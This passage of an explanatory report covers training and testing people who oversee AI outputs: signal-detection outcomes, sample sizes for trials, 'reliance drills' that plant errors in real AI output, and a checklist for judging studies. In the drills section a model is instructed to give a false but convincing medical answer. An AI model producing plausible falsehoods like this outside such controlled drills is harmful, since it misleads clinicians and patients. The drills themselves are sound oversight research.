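| Better discrimination | 55% | 55% | 3% | 60% | 2.0, 2.0 |
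| General suspicion | 55% | 55% | 10% | 60% | 1.4, 1.4 |
| Overconfidence | 40% | 40% | 5% | 80% | 1.4, 1.4 |
| A rule that fails on new cases | 75% | 25% | 5% | 60% | 2.3, 1.0 |

*Better discrimination* is the result a trainer hopes for. People catch more errors of both kinds and reject fewer correct summaries.

In *general suspicion*, the catch rate rises just as much, but d′ doesn't change and c falls from about 0.9 to 0.6. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in their language-model reviewers, whose d′ hardly changed while they rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work. General suspicion isn't always a failure, since with the clinic's weights the suspicious group does about 269 units of harm per 1,000 summaries and the control group about 277. It does the most harm where the AI is much better than the people checking it. In a deception-detection task that *Beyond AI advice*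 analysed, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, and simply accepting more advice would have helped them.

*Overconfidence* does not show in the first three columns. The course has changed only how well people expect to perform, and experimenters can detect that only by asking them before the test.

Pooling the two failure types in the last row would be misleading, because the average catch rate is 50%, ten points above control. The group has learned a rule that works on the practised failure families but makes its members less likely than untrained staff to notice other failures. If an update replaced the old failures with new ones, the clinic would be worse off than before the course. Real results may combine several of these patterns.

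### How many people

Take the simplest comparison, with two courses and one failure per person, and suppose practice raises the catch rate from p₁ = 40% to p₂ = 55%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (80% *power*) and a 5% two-sided risk of a false positive. Each group then needs

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

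where p̄ is the average of the two rates, 47.5%. The top comes to about 3.89 and the bottom is 0.15² = 0.0225, so n is about 173 and the trial needs 346 people. If a fifth of them leave before the six-week test, it should start with 217 per group.

Testing each person on several failures reduces the number of people needed, but only to a point, because someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the next. With m failures per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the number needed per group is multiplied by (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m. If the correlation is 0.3, four failures cut the number from 173 to about 83, ten cut it to 64, and adding more could never cut it below 52. At a realistic error rate, each person would also need to review 200 summaries to encounter four failures, which would take six hours and forty minutes. Only the first failure is a surprise, so the plan should name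 it as the main outcome and treat the others as extra information.

Interactions are much more expensive. Let V be the variance of a single result. With N people split into two courses, the variance of the difference between them is

V / (N/2) + V / (N/2) = 4V / N.

To ask whether stress changes the effect of training, researchers split the same people into four groups and subtract one difference from another. Each group now has N/4 people, and the variance is

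4 × V / (N/4) = 16V / N.

The variance of the interaction estimate is four times as large, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times the total sample, about 1,384 people. That is enough to detect a 15-point benefit in calm conditions that vanishes under stress. If stress removes only half the benefit, the interaction is half as big and the total rises to about 5,536. The 2023 statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* is named after this case. A trial with 80% power for the main effect has 10% power for an interaction half its size, and significant estimates of that interaction are on average more than three times too large. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives sample sizes that quadruple in the same way as the interaction shrinks, from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624.

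MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* argues instead that interactions are in principle as easy to detect as main effects. The dispute is partly about what it means for the two to be "the same size". If training adds 40 points in calm conditions and nothing under stress, its average effect is 20 points and the interaction is 40, and both need the same sample size to detect. A clinic that expects stress to weaken the effect of training rather than abolish it would need a larger sample to detect the interaction.

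| Question | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| Does practice beat instruction by 15 points, with one failure each? | 346 |
| The same, with four failures each | 166 |
| Is the benefit 15 points smaller for unpractised failures, when everyone meets one of each type? | about 484 |
| Is the benefit 15 points smaller under stress? | about 1,384 |
| Does stress reduce transfer to unpractised failures by 15 points, with one failure each? | about 5,536 |

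The third question needs fewer participants than the fourth because each person serves as her own comparison, which cancels out some of the differences between people. But one of the two failures has to come second, so it will be less surprising. The last question involves a three-way interaction. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, a study of 100 people has to grow to at least 400 to show that something eliminates the effect, and to 1,600 for a three-way version.

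Few employers can recruit 5,000 reviewers. A more realistic trial would test everyone under stress, start with a type of failure they had not practised, and compare the three courses with 173 people each, or 519 in all. This would address the question that matters most to the clinics and leave the comparison with calm conditions to a larger study. Dividing the same 519 people into twelve groups would leave about 43 in each.

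If a small trial finds no significant interaction, training may still work better for some groups or conditions than for others. The orthopaedic study makes this point about its own result, a p-value of 0.10 for whether senior and less senior physicians benefited differently. A significant effect in calm conditions and a non-significant one under stress don't show that stress changes the effect of training. The analysis has to test the difference between the two effects.

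### Covert tests at work

Even a well-disguised trial takes place in a test room. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose testing people at their desks instead. In a *reliance drill*, an investigator deliberately worsens the output of the real AI system and watches whether the user follows it. The drill is modelled on phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails.

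The procedure has five steps:

1. **Decide how to impair the AI.** The mistake must matter without being obvious. An investigator can edit the output by hand or instruct the model to mislead. Told to give a false but convincing answer, GPT-4o mini attributed a heart sound to the wrong condition and supplied a plausible reason.
2. **Assess the risk.** An unannounced drill during normal work is realistic but dangerous if nobody can stop it in time. Where the stakes are always too high, as in nuclear command, drills belong only in a training environment.
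3. **Run the drill.**
4. **Look for harm.** The investigator corrects any consequences of the false output, debriefs the user, and watches for anxiety, low morale and excessive scepticism.
5. **Correct over-reliance.** The response starts with a warning and escalates to a course if necessary. If many people fail, the organisation may have to redesign the work or withdraw the AI.

Hunter and colleagues illustrate this with doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important medical error. The system would stop these emails from being sent, and doctors could suspend the drills when something was urgent.

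At that rate, a doctor who sends 50 emails a day would face about 12 drills a year. If she caught 40% of them, the margin of error on her score would be nearly 30 percentage points either way. Drills this rare are enough to compare two groups of a few hundred doctors, but too few to single out an individual fairly.

As described, the drill also has the flaw of any test that contains only mistakes, because a doctor who rewrites every draft passes. Hunter and colleagues recognise under-reliance as a problem and suggest that researchers could test for it as well as over-reliance. The simplest remedy is to record what the same doctors do with a matched sample of correct drafts. Their definition creates another difficulty because it counts someone as over-reliant only if she would have done better on her own. A doctor who accepts an error on a subject she knows nothing about fails the drill without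 being over-reliant in that sense.

Hunter and colleagues raise several ethical objections themselves. Staff may feel that their employer is trying to trick them, or may switch to an unmonitored AI tool to avoid the drills. Beyond these objections, a doctor who has read a false dose may still remember it after the email is blocked, and she may see another patient before the debriefing. Staff who know about the drills may also mistake a real failure for a drill and not report it.

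An employer can reduce these harms by telling staff that there will be drills but not when, keeping individual results out of appraisals, debriefing people within minutes, and letting someone outside management stop the programme. Patients have not agreed to any of this, so a reliable barrier must stop every false output from reaching them.

Hunter and colleagues also sketch a trial of the drills. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two drills followed by feedback. Comparing total scores would show whether the drills had made students too sceptical, but not whether practising doctors stay alert for months, which is the reason for running drills at work. The clinics could test this in their own trial by using a few drills as the six-week test for some staff and an announced test for the rest.

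### Judging a published trial

A reader can put these questions to any study that claims a course improves oversight of AI:

1. Did the researchers assign people at random, and did the control group spend as long on something else?
2. How often was the AI wrong in the test, and how often is it wrong at work?
3. Do the results include overrides of right outputs, so that a reader can calculate d′ and c?
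4. Did the AI make the errors itself, or did somebody plant them? Who decided that they were errors, and had that person seen the AI's answer?
5. Did the test include whole families of failures that the course left out, along with right outputs on similar cases?
6. Did participants know they were looking for errors, and do the authors report the first failure separately?
7. If the study claims to cover stress, did any measurement differ between the calm and stressful conditions?
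8. Did anyone test the participants again after weeks of ordinary work, on new cases, or with a new version of the model?
9. Did the authors name their main outcome and sample size beforehand, and was the trial large enough for any interaction they report?
10. What did people do after overriding, and how much harm did the needless overrides cause?
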